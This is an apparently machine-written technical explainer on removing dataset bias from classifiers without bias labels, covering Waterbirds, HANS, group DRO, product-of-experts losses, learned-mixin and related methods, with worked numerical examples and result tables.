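# Debiasing models without bias labels: hand-built bias-only models and weak or early-stopped learners

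## What is dataset bias, and what does it mean to remove it without bias labels?

Dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that lets a model predict the labels without learning the intended task. For example, a classifier may be trained to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds show water behind the bird and most photographs of landbirds do not, so a model can score well by using only the background, but it then misclassifies a gull in a forest.

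Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network of the time) classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the worst combination of bird and background.

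The same problem occurs in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large training set for this task, second sentences that reuse the words of the first tend to follow from it. A model can therefore treat shared words as a sign of entailment and wrongly accept that "mouse caught a cat" follows from "cat caught a mouse". HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which shared words don't predict entailment, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, has 84.5% accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples and 61.5% on HANS.

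The background and the shared words are bias features (also called shortcuts), which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The shape of the bird and the meaning of the sentences are intended features, which determine the label in the task as people intend it. Researchers have studied this problem under several names. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list several, including shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias.

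People decide which feature is the intended one. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress that tasks are not inherent to data. For example, the Waterbirds images could also be used to train a habitat detector, and the bird would then be the bias feature.

An example is bias-aligned if the bias feature points to its right label, and bias-conflicting if the bias feature points to a wrong one. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of all four groups in the Waterbirds training set:

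| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%. The other 240 are the only evidence in the training set that the task is not to classify the background. *AIM* (2025) describes two versions of Waterbirds in common use, this 95% version and a 100% version that lacks such evidence because every training bird has the matching background.

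### Training and measuring

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average loss over all training examples. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Every image has equal weight in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for only 1.2% of the total weight.

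The ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, including those 56 images, and failed only on new ones. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) say that the network uses the background for most images and memorises the few exceptions in ways that do not carry over to new images. As they enlarged their models under standard training, average error kept falling, but error on the worst group stayed near 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

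In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn like the training data. It is a poor detector of bias, because the bias feature works there too. (The Waterbirds test set spreads each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds, so researchers compute the accuracy of each group and weight the four figures by the training proportions to get an "average".)

Two other measures expose the bias. The first is accuracy on a challenge set, which is a test set, such as HANS, built so that relying on a particular bias gives wrong answers. Challenge sets cover only biases that somebody has already thought of. The second is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples that share the same label and the same value of the bias feature. It needs no special test set, but it does need bias labels on the test data, which record each example's value of the bias feature.

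Worst-group accuracy can depend on few examples. Blond men, the usual worst group in CelebA, number only 180 in the test set, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points for the standard model's score. Baselines also vary between papers. Standard training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the 2019 experiment above, 72.6% in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and 76.8% in *ExMap*. The architecture was the same, but the training settings and stopping rules differed. A ten-point gain therefore means little unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

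### What people know about the bias

Methods for removing dataset bias differ most in how much they require people to know about it. There are four levels.

At the top, people have a bias label on every training example. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, works here. Instead of the average loss over all examples it minimises the largest of the group averages:

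minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore gain influence over training.

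Having the labels was not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO did better when a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. It then reached 86.7% on CelebA, against 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty. The best-tuned models reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

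Group DRO has become the standard comparison for methods that get less information. Liu and colleagues treat it as an oracle, an upper bound on what one might expect without bias labels in training, and report how much of the gap between standard training and group DRO a method closes. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 72.6%, their own method 86.7%, and group DRO 91.4%, so their method closed 75% of the gap.

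The bound is a convention, though, and later work has exceeded it. *ExMap* reports 92.5% on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or validation. It infers groups for the validation images and retrains the network's last layer on those images. The designers of Waterbirds balanced the validation set, so 599 of its 1,199 images are bias-conflicting, far more than in the training set.

Full labelling is often expensive. For a set of online comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. But bias labels are nearly free when a rule can compute the bias feature. For one known bias in MNLI, the link between negation and contradiction, Sagawa and colleagues searched the second sentence of each example for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

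One level down are all the hand-built methods, for which people have no bias labels but can describe the bias well enough to build a bias-only model, which uses only the bias feature. For natural language inference, this might be a small classifier over counts of shared words. For questions about images, it might be a model that gets the question but no image. The main model then trains in an ensemble with the bias-only model, commonly a product of experts, and is used alone at test time.

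Utama and colleagues count a bias as unknown when the available information is too vague for existing methods to identify the examples likely to contain it. By that definition, a bias is still unknown if researchers have only a general suspicion that crowdsourced sentences contain give-away phrases. To turn that suspicion into a usable model, someone has to analyze the particular dataset, and repeat the analysis for each new one.

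With even less knowledge, people have bias labels only for a small validation set. Most weak-learner methods use such labels in practice. *Just Train Twice*, for instance, trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies (the error set), and gives those examples more weight when it trains the main model. Neither stage uses a bias label, but Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first stage and the size of the extra weight by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Labelling a small validation set takes much less work than labelling the training set, although, as they acknowledge, somebody still has to know what the bias is to define the groups.

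In the setting with the least information, people know nothing about the bias. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if every training example is bias-aligned and no other information is available, the problem is unsolvable in principle, because the data fit the intended rule and the biased rule equally well. A few bias-conflicting examples make it solvable, but only with an assumption about which rule is the biased one. The usual assumption is that the bias feature is easier to learn than the intended feature, so a weak learner (an auxiliary model limited by small size, little data or short training) will learn it first. If that assumption is false, the method can steer the main model away from the task.

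Weak-learner methods aim for this bottom level, and their training procedures reach it. Utama and colleagues simulated it by keeping what they knew about each dataset's bias out of training and using the challenge sets only for evaluation. But a method has not reached this level if it needs bias labels to choose its settings, even if it trains without them. In this literature, "without bias labels" normally means that the training examples have no bias labels.

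### The recurring datasets

The same few datasets appear in most of the experiments.

| Training data | Task | Bias feature | Where the bias feature fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it or neither? | Shared words; negation words | HANS, where shared words do not settle the answer |
| FEVER | Does the evidence support or refute a claim? | Wording of the claim alone | Symmetric test, which pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence |
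| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | Shared words | PAWS, pairs with nearly the same words and often different meanings |
| VQA-CP | Answer a question about an image | The question alone (bananas are "yellow") | Its test split, where the usual answers to each type of question differ |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land, landbirds on water |
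| CelebA | Blond hair or not? | Gender | Blond men |
| Colored MNIST | Classify a handwritten digit | Colour of the digit | Digits in an unusual colour for their class |

The drops on the other language tests were as steep as the one on HANS. In Utama and colleagues' 2020 experiments, BERT fell from 85.6% on ordinary FEVER examples to 63.1% on the symmetric test. On question pairs that are not duplicates, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 92.9 on QQP to 17.6 on PAWS.

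The version of Colored MNIST in *ExMap* has two classes, digits up to 4 and digits above 4. Each class is assigned a colour, red or green, and 99% of its images have that colour. That leaves 485 bias-conflicting images out of 50,000. Standard training reached 99.3% accuracy on average and 39.6% on the worst group.

CelebA does not divide neatly into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. Its training set has 71,629 women who are not blond, 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Only 2% of the men are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair. But only 24% of the women are blond, so a woman is still probably not blond. Papers often count women without blond hair as bias-conflicting, although they are the largest group in the data. Blond men are the group that standard models get wrong, and results on CelebA mostly reflect how well a method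 classifies them.

These benchmarks are old, and the ResNet-50 and BERT scores are outdated, but the datasets are still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes Waterbirds and prompts Qwen3-VL, a recent model that takes both images and text, to ignore the background.

### Dataset bias and social unfairness

"Bias" here refers to a statistical pattern in the data. Utama and colleagues, who complain that papers use the word for different things, classify their own subject as "label bias", which means that the relation between a feature and the label in the training data differs substantially from the one at test time. Bias in this sense need not harm anyone. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data that fairness researchers use, includes Waterbirds and lists its sensitive features as "none".

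The two senses overlap when the bias feature is an attribute of people, such as gender in CelebA. Toxic comment detection is a more consequential case. Liu and colleagues describe training data in which mentions of certain races or religions correlate with toxicity. A model that learns this correlation does poorly on harmless comments that mention those groups, so correcting the dataset bias would also correct an injustice.

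A model can also be unfair without dataset bias. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a credit model that must not use disability, gender, ethnicity or religion. If one of these attributes predicted default as well after deployment as it did in training, there would be no dataset bias to remove, but the objection to using the attribute would remain. The goals differ too, since much fairness research tries to equalise the loss across groups, while worst-group accuracy depends only on the lowest group's score, however far ahead the other groups are.

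## How is a hand-built bias-only model factored out of training?

Deleting a known bias from the input seldom works for text. The word "not" in the second sentence of an MNLI pair is a clue to contradiction, but removing it changes the sentence's meaning. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, locate the bias in the relation between the feature and the label rather than in the feature itself. They and several other groups that year left the input unchanged and modified the training loss.

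In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model on the training set and freeze it. They then combine its class probabilities with the main model's for each training example, compute the loss on the combined prediction, and update only the main model. The bias-only model already supplies whatever the bias can predict, so the main model reduces the loss mainly by learning something else. At test time they drop the bias-only model.

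### Building the bias-only model

A bias-only model should do well on the training data and badly on examples where the bias doesn't predict the label. Its designers have no examples from the challenge set, so they build it from what they know about the dataset.

For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues gave the bias-only model a single feature, the question type. The dataset assigns each question to one of 65 types according to its first few words, such as "What color is". The model does not receive the rest of the question or the image. It can learn, for example, that "tennis" is the most common answer to questions starting with "What sport" in the training set, but in the test set the most common answer is "skiing".

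Their bias-only model for HANS is a linear classifier over five features of a sentence pair. The first three are whether the second sentence is a subsequence of the first, whether all its words occur in the first, and what percentage of them do. The other two use word vectors to measure the average and maximum distance between words in one sentence and their closest matches in the other. The researchers also forced the model to give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, so it could only learn to separate entailment from the rest. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) added a feature for whether the second sentence is a subtree of the first sentence's parse.

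SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model marks the start and end of the answer in a passage. Models trained on it tend to pick a sentence that shares many words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD exploits this by adding a distractor sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The bias-only model of Clark and colleagues scores each sentence by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, a count of shared words in which rare words weigh more, and gives every word in the sentence that same score. A second version ignores pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never share those with the question. That version relies on knowledge of how the test set was made, which people who find a bias in their own data would not have.

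The most common design for language inference is a model that sees only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. No one can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both, so accuracy above guessing suggests that the wording gives away the label. He and colleagues trained BERT this way, and it reached 52.5% on MNLI and 61.8% on SNLI, an older inference dataset built from image captions, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues built the equivalent for FEVER, a model that reads the claim without the evidence.

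Deciding how much a bias-only model should be able to do is harder. He and colleagues also trained a classifier on both sentences as unordered bags of words, and it reached 81.2% on SNLI. This model can't fully capture the pair's meaning because it ignores word order. But the words still narrow down what a sentence could mean, so, as He and colleagues acknowledge, not all of its accuracy is due to bias. Factoring out such a model also removes some legitimate evidence.

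*DBR* (2025) suggests tighter limits on the bias-only model. Its model has a simple structure and receives only a limited set of shortcut words as input, which restricts what it can learn from. It trains for one epoch on 1,000 to 3,000 MNLI examples, a small set that reduces how much it can learn.

The bias-only model could also overfit, which is a risk because both models train on the same examples. If it memorised the bias-conflicting examples, it would predict their labels correctly and confidently, and the main model would lose its best evidence against the bias. Clark and colleagues warn about this but consider their bias-only models simple enough to avoid it.

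### Deriving the product of experts

The standard way to combine the two models is to multiply their probabilities. The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Let B stand for the bias features of an example, R for everything else about it, and y for the label. Then

P(y | B, R) ∝ P(y | R) · P(B | y, R)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class". Now assume that B and R are independent given the label. In Waterbirds, this would mean that among the waterbirds, the background gives no further information about the bird's appearance. R then drops out of the last factor, and a second use of Bayes' rule turns that factor around:

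P(y | B, R) ∝ P(y | R) · P(B | y) ∝ P(y | R) · P(y | B) / P(y)

Standard training fits the left side. The goal is P(y | R), a prediction that doesn't use the bias. We usually can't train a model for it directly because we have no version of the input with the bias removed. But a bias-only model can estimate P(y | B). If we then train the main model so that the product of the two models fits the training data, the main model is left to estimate P(y | R).

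The class prior P(y) is how common each class is overall. Clark and colleagues leave it out, for a different reason on each task. The classes in MNLI are equally common, so dividing by the prior changes nothing. Their question-answering models choose positions in a passage, so the bias-only model can't easily learn a prior. For VQA-CP they want to remove the prior anyway, because the most common answers change between training and test.

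On unbalanced data, the omission makes the main model learn P(y | R) / P(y), which amounts to treating all classes as equally common. For example, if 90% of examples belong to one of two classes and an example has no informative features, the main model would give each class a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

Without the prior, and with p for the main model's probabilities and b for the bias-only model's, the ensemble's probability for class j is

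e_j = p_j · b_j / Σ_k p_k · b_k

and the loss is −log e_y, where y is the correct class. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, show that this loss is lowest when p is proportional to P(y | x) / b. The main model therefore divides out whatever the bias-only model predicts, including its errors. A zero in b is especially harmful, since it rules out that class whatever the main model predicts. The VQA-CP bias-only model does assign zeros to some answers, so Clark and colleagues add a small learned amount to its probabilities.

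DRiFt, a method from He and colleagues, uses the same loss but derives it differently. It adds the two models' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities and rescaling. In their description, the main model fits the residual, the part of the label that the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Training converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four.

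The same decomposition appears in current work on large language models. With two classes it becomes a sum of log-odds:

log-odds of y given the whole input = log-odds of y given R + a shift that depends only on B

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a shortcut after training. Another model rewrites the test input once for each value of the shortcut, such as each gender in a biography, and the method averages the language model's predictions over the rewrites. This requires no retraining, but like a hand-built bias-only model, it requires people to know the shortcut.

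### What the product does to the gradient

The effect on the main model is clearest in the gradient. Write m for the main model's logits. The softmax's own rescaling cancels, so the ensemble's probabilities are softmax(m + log b), and the derivative of the loss is

∂loss / ∂m_j = e_j − 1 if j is the correct class, and e_j otherwise

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, raising the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − e_y and lowering every other logit in proportion to e_j. Standard training has the same form with p in place of e, so it raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y. The bias-only model isn't updated, but it affects the main model's updates through e.

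*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), which uses a small general-purpose model as the auxiliary model instead of a hand-built one, sets out three cases for a two-class problem. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m + w), where σ is the logistic function, and m and w are the main and auxiliary models' logits for the correct class.

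- The auxiliary model is confident and right. With w = 5, a main model that is still undecided (m = 0) gets a pull of 0.007, where standard training would give 0.5. The main model learns almost nothing from the example.
- The auxiliary model is unsure. With w = 0 the pull is exactly that of standard training.
- The auxiliary model is confident and wrong. With w = −5, even a main model that is already 99.3% sure of the right answer (m = 5) gets a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.007. It has to become far more certain to make up for the other model's mistake.

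Suppose there are three classes, and the bias-only model gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) while the main model gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Multiplying the two probabilities for each class gives 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives the ensemble's probabilities, which are about (0.84, 0.08, 0.08).

If class 1 is correct, the example is bias-aligned. The ensemble already gives class 1 a probability of 0.84, so the gradient that raises its logit shrinks from 0.60 to 0.16. If class 2 is correct, the example is bias-conflicting, and the gradient that raises the class 2 logit grows from 0.70 to 0.92. The gradient that lowers the logit of class 1, which the bias favors, also grows, from 0.40 to 0.84, while the one that lowers the class 3 logit shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08. The main model therefore learns mainly to prefer class 2 to class 1.

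Suppose that, across many such examples, only the bias feature is informative, and that class 1 is correct in 80% of them and each other class in 10%. Under standard training, the average pull on class 1's logit is 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40, so the main model learns the bias. In the ensemble, the average pull is 0.80 − 0.84 = −0.04, so the logit falls slightly until the main model gives each class a probability of one third, which is the right answer for a model that ignores the bias.

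### Reweighting the examples

A simpler approach uses the bias-only model only to set a weight for each example. Clark and colleagues include it as a baseline, with the loss

−(1 − b_y) · log p_y

Reweighting gives a training example less weight the more probability the bias-only model assigns to its correct label. These weights are fixed before the main model starts training, whereas in a product of experts, an example's influence on training also depends on what the main model has learned so far.

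Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalise this as debiased focal loss, in which the weight is (1 − b_y)^γ. Setting γ = 0 gives standard training, γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' baseline, and larger values reduce the weight of biased examples more steeply. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default. Xiong and colleagues also analyse a third choice, weighting each example by 1 / b_y, which has the same optimum as the product of experts.

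The three-class example shows the differences. The last column again covers the case where only the bias feature is informative, so a fully debiased model would give class 1 a probability of 0.33.

| Loss on one example | Pull on the correct logit if class 1 is correct | Pull if class 2 is correct | Probability of class 1 at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: −log p_y | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
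| Reweighting: −(1 − b_y) · log p_y | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Inverse reweighting: −(1 / b_y) · log p_y | 0.75 | 7.00 | 0.33 |
| Product of experts: −log e_y | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

With these numbers, the weight 1 − b_y removes only part of the bias, while γ = 2 overcorrects and biases the main model against class 1. With two classes, 1 − b_y would remove the bias exactly. Inverse reweighting has the right optimum, but it can make training erratic because an example with b_y = 0.01 counts a hundred times. In a product of experts, an example's pull never exceeds 1.

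Using a single weight per example also discards information. Suppose a bias feature rules out one of three classes but doesn't distinguish the other two. The bias-only model then gives the correct class a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so all examples get about the same weight and reweighting does nearly nothing. The product of experts still works because it uses the whole distribution, including the low probability of the excluded class.

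The names of these losses can be misleading. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trains with a weighted loss but calls it a product of experts. The weight is 1 / (c^1.5 + ε), where c is the bias-only model's highest probability for any class and ε is a constant. Because c doesn't depend on the correct label, an example gets the same low weight whether the bias-only model is confidently right or confidently wrong. The other losses instead rely on examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong to correct the main model.

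### Letting the strength vary

The derivation of the product assumes independence given the label, an assumption Clark and colleagues think will often be too strong. If the main model can detect from the rest of the input that the bias is unreliable for a certain kind of example, it can distort its own predictions to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. The distortion remains when the main model is used alone.

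Their solution, learned-mixin, adds a gate g(x) that sets how much the bias-only model counts on each example:

e = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The gate is softplus(v · h), where h is the main model's last hidden layer, v is a vector learned along with the other parameters, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). Softplus is always positive, so the gate can't reverse the bias. A gate of 1 gives the ordinary product, and a gate near 0 removes almost all of the bias-only model's influence. In the three-class example, the ensemble's probability for class 1 is 0.65 with a gate of 0.5, 0.84 with a gate of 1, and 0.98 with a gate of 2.

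Because the gate is learned, training can also set it close to zero and let the main model absorb the bias into p, which is the same as standard training. The optimum that Xiong and colleagues derived does not apply to learned-mixin with its gate, so nothing guarantees that the main model divides out the bias.

Learned-mixin+H discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

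Here H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Entropy is highest when the gate is 0, because the distribution is then uniform. For the bias-only probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 1.10 with a gate of 0, 0.64 with a gate of 1 and 0.16 with a gate of 2. The penalty therefore favours a large gate. On one version of Adversarial SQuAD, it raised the average gate from 0.13 to 5.16.

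The best λ ranged from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. Clark and colleagues chose it by accuracy on the test sets because they had no suitable validation data, and they call this an important caveat.

A cruder control is to use one exponent for all examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do this when they apply a model to other inference datasets, which contain the bias to different degrees. In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues change the exponent over time instead. At step t of T they raise b to the power

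α_t = 1 − t · (1 − a) / T

and rescale it. The exponent starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to a chosen value a, so biased examples gradually regain influence over the main model. If a is 0, training ends as standard training, and the main model may pick the bias up again.

### Training both models at once

The bias-only model doesn't have to be frozen. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train it together with the main model, using the same product of experts or debiased focal loss. The bias-only model learns from its own cross-entropy loss and the main model from the combined loss. The two may share parts, such as the sentence encoder, but the bias-only loss doesn't update those parts because it would teach them to represent the bias. The bias-only model's predictions are close to uniform at the start, so the main model's first updates resemble standard training, whereas a frozen bias-only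 model affects them from the first step.

They also handle several biases at once. With two bias-only models, the ensemble's probabilities are proportional to p · b₁ · b₂. For MNLI, they combine a hypothesis-only model with one for word overlap and sentence structure. They keep the models separate because a single classifier over all the features could learn relations between the biases. But the product counts each model as separate evidence, so the correction is too strong when two models detect the same cue. If both give (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), for example, the effect is the same as squaring one of them. For debiased focal loss, they average the bias-only models' outputs instead of multiplying them.

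RUBi is another method with joint training, which Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, designed for questions about images. A branch that sees only the question produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. These numbers form a mask, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by it before computing the loss:

masked score = main model's score × σ(question branch's output)

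For a question about the colour of a banana, the mask is higher for "yellow" than for other colours. If the banana in the image is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask still favours "yellow", and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. As in a product of experts, bias-aligned examples contribute less to the loss and bias-conflicting ones contribute more.

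RUBi adds a second loss for the question branch's own answers so that the branch captures the bias well. This loss updates the branch but not the question encoder that it shares with the main model. The main loss updates everything except the classifier that produces the branch's own answers.

The probabilistic derivation doesn't cover RUBi, because the mask multiplies raw scores rather than probabilities. A small mask value moves scores towards zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. RUBi is therefore better understood as a heuristic that changes the loss in the right direction in typical cases.

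Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, object that RUBi and learned-mixin discard the question branch after training, even though a question carries useful context as well as bias. For example, "What color" rightly narrows the answers to colours, though it shouldn't favour yellow. Their method keeps the branch at test time and subtracts the question-only score from the score for question and image together, so the main model can no longer be used without the branch. They show that RUBi and learned-mixin are special cases of this framework.

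### Keeping the biased examples in training

All these losses reduce what the main model learns from bias-aligned examples. Clark and colleagues point out that this effectively shrinks the training set. The bias-aligned examples often contain the intended features too, and ideally the main model would have to solve them without using the bias.

Confidence regularisation is an attempt to keep them. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, make the main model less confident on biased examples instead of reducing their weight. They first train a teacher, a model with the same architecture as the main model, by standard training on the full dataset. A bias-only model then gives each example a bias weight β, which is its probability for the correct label. They use β to flatten the teacher's probabilities t:

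s_j = t_j^(1 − β) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − β)

The main model trains to match s instead of the original label, with the loss −Σ_j s_j · log p_j. s equals the teacher's probabilities when β is 0 and approaches a uniform distribution as β approaches 1.

For example, a teacher might predict probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). If the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8, the target becomes (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). Class 1 still has the highest probability, but the main model is trained to be less confident in it. If the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the target is (0.87, 0.06, 0.06), close to the teacher's own prediction.

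This correction is milder than a product of experts. In the earlier example, where only the bias feature is informative and class 1 is correct 80% of the time, a well-fitted teacher would give (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The average target for class 1 would be about 0.50, well below 0.80 but above the one third that a model ignoring the bias would assign. The main model may therefore still favor the biased answer when no other feature is informative.

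The method has no settings to tune, which helps when there is no validation set with the bias removed. But it needs three rounds of training instead of two, one each for the bias-only model, the teacher and the main model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) adds that joint training is difficult here, because the teacher has to be finished before the main model can learn from it. *MiMu* (2025) still uses the method as a standard comparison, alongside example reweighting and the product of experts.

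## What does factoring out a known bias gain, and when does it go wrong?

In 2019 Clark and colleagues raised scores on all four challenge sets they tried, though no single way of using the bias-only model was best on every set. For each task they took a main model that already worked well, kept its settings unchanged, and compared standard training with each of their losses. The scores below, in percent, are for the main model alone.

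| Challenge set | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin+H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP (accuracy) | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent version (F1) | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places (exact match) | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people (exact match) | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
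| HANS with BERT (accuracy) | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |

TriviaQA-CP is a reading test that Clark and colleagues built. They removed every question about places (or about people) from the training data and tested only on those questions, so a model that has learned to avoid place names does badly. The bias-only model receives only the type of name, if any, that each word in the passage belongs to.

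Learned-mixin+H did best everywhere except on HANS, but its figures are probably optimistic because the researchers tuned its penalty on the test sets. On VQA-CP almost all of the gain depended on the gate, since the ordinary product added less than one point. The gate tended to be large when the bias-only model was likely to be right (a rank correlation of 0.77). For example, "2" is the usual answer to "How many", and the gate was 5.61 for one training image with two animals but 0.17 for an image with 17 birds.

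These gains usually come with some loss of in-distribution accuracy, as expected, because the bias helps there. On ordinary SQuAD questions, learned-mixin+H lowered F1 from 80.6 to 75.9. On TriviaQA-CP, the score of the model trained without questions about places fell less, from 59.3 to 57.7. On MNLI, BERT fell from 84.2% to 83.5% with reweighting and to 83.0% with the product.

Averaging the HANS results hides a second drawback, which is lower accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. After standard training, BERT accepted nearly every pair as entailment, so it was right on 98% of those pairs and 26% of the others. With the product, these figures became 65% and 71%. The 5.5-point gain in the average therefore combines a 45-point gain on one half of the test with a 34-point loss on the other. Reweighting shifted accuracy in the same directions but by less, to 78%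 and 61%.

A smaller recurrent network gained even less. With the product it reached 53.7% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. It labeled 75% of the entailment pairs as entailment, but also 68% of the non-entailment pairs, so it had learned to answer "entailment" less often but had barely learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

### A 2026 trial on SNLI

Mathew revisited the idea in 2026 with ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, and a hypothesis-only auxiliary model. The loss is a form of reweighting, as explained above. Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of examples on which the main model's prediction matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

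A main model that was always right would agree with the hypothesis-only model on exactly the examples the hypothesis-only model gets right, so the ideal agreement equals the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives this accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. The 57.7% figure can't be correct if the other figures are. If the hypothesis-only model is right on 57.7% of the examples and the debiased model on 89.1%, both are right on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement of 45.0%. If 45.8% is correct, the debiased model agrees with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would.

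The evidence for better robustness is thin. Mathew reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on purpose-built behavioural tests, and a rise from 78.9% to 82.7% on 150 test examples with negation and shared words, a difference of about six examples. The study includes no established challenge set such as HANS, and its comparison of debiasing strengths is labelled "simulated" in the caption. The results suggest little more than that weak debiasing can be applied on SNLI with little loss of accuracy.

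### Three failures on planted biases

To study the losses, Clark and colleagues planted biases in MNLI. They added a token to the start of the second sentence of each pair, using "0", "1" and "2" for the three classes. The bias-only model received only this token as input. In the test set they chose the token at random, so any reliance on it lowered accuracy. They also trained a network with random tokens throughout, which gives an upper bound.

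In the Indicator version, the token matches the correct class 80% of the time. In Excluder, it matches only 3% of the time, so it is mostly useful for ruling out a class. In Dependent, a second token at the end of the sentence shows whether the first is reliable.

| Accuracy with random tokens | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
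| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin+H | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Trained without the bias | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

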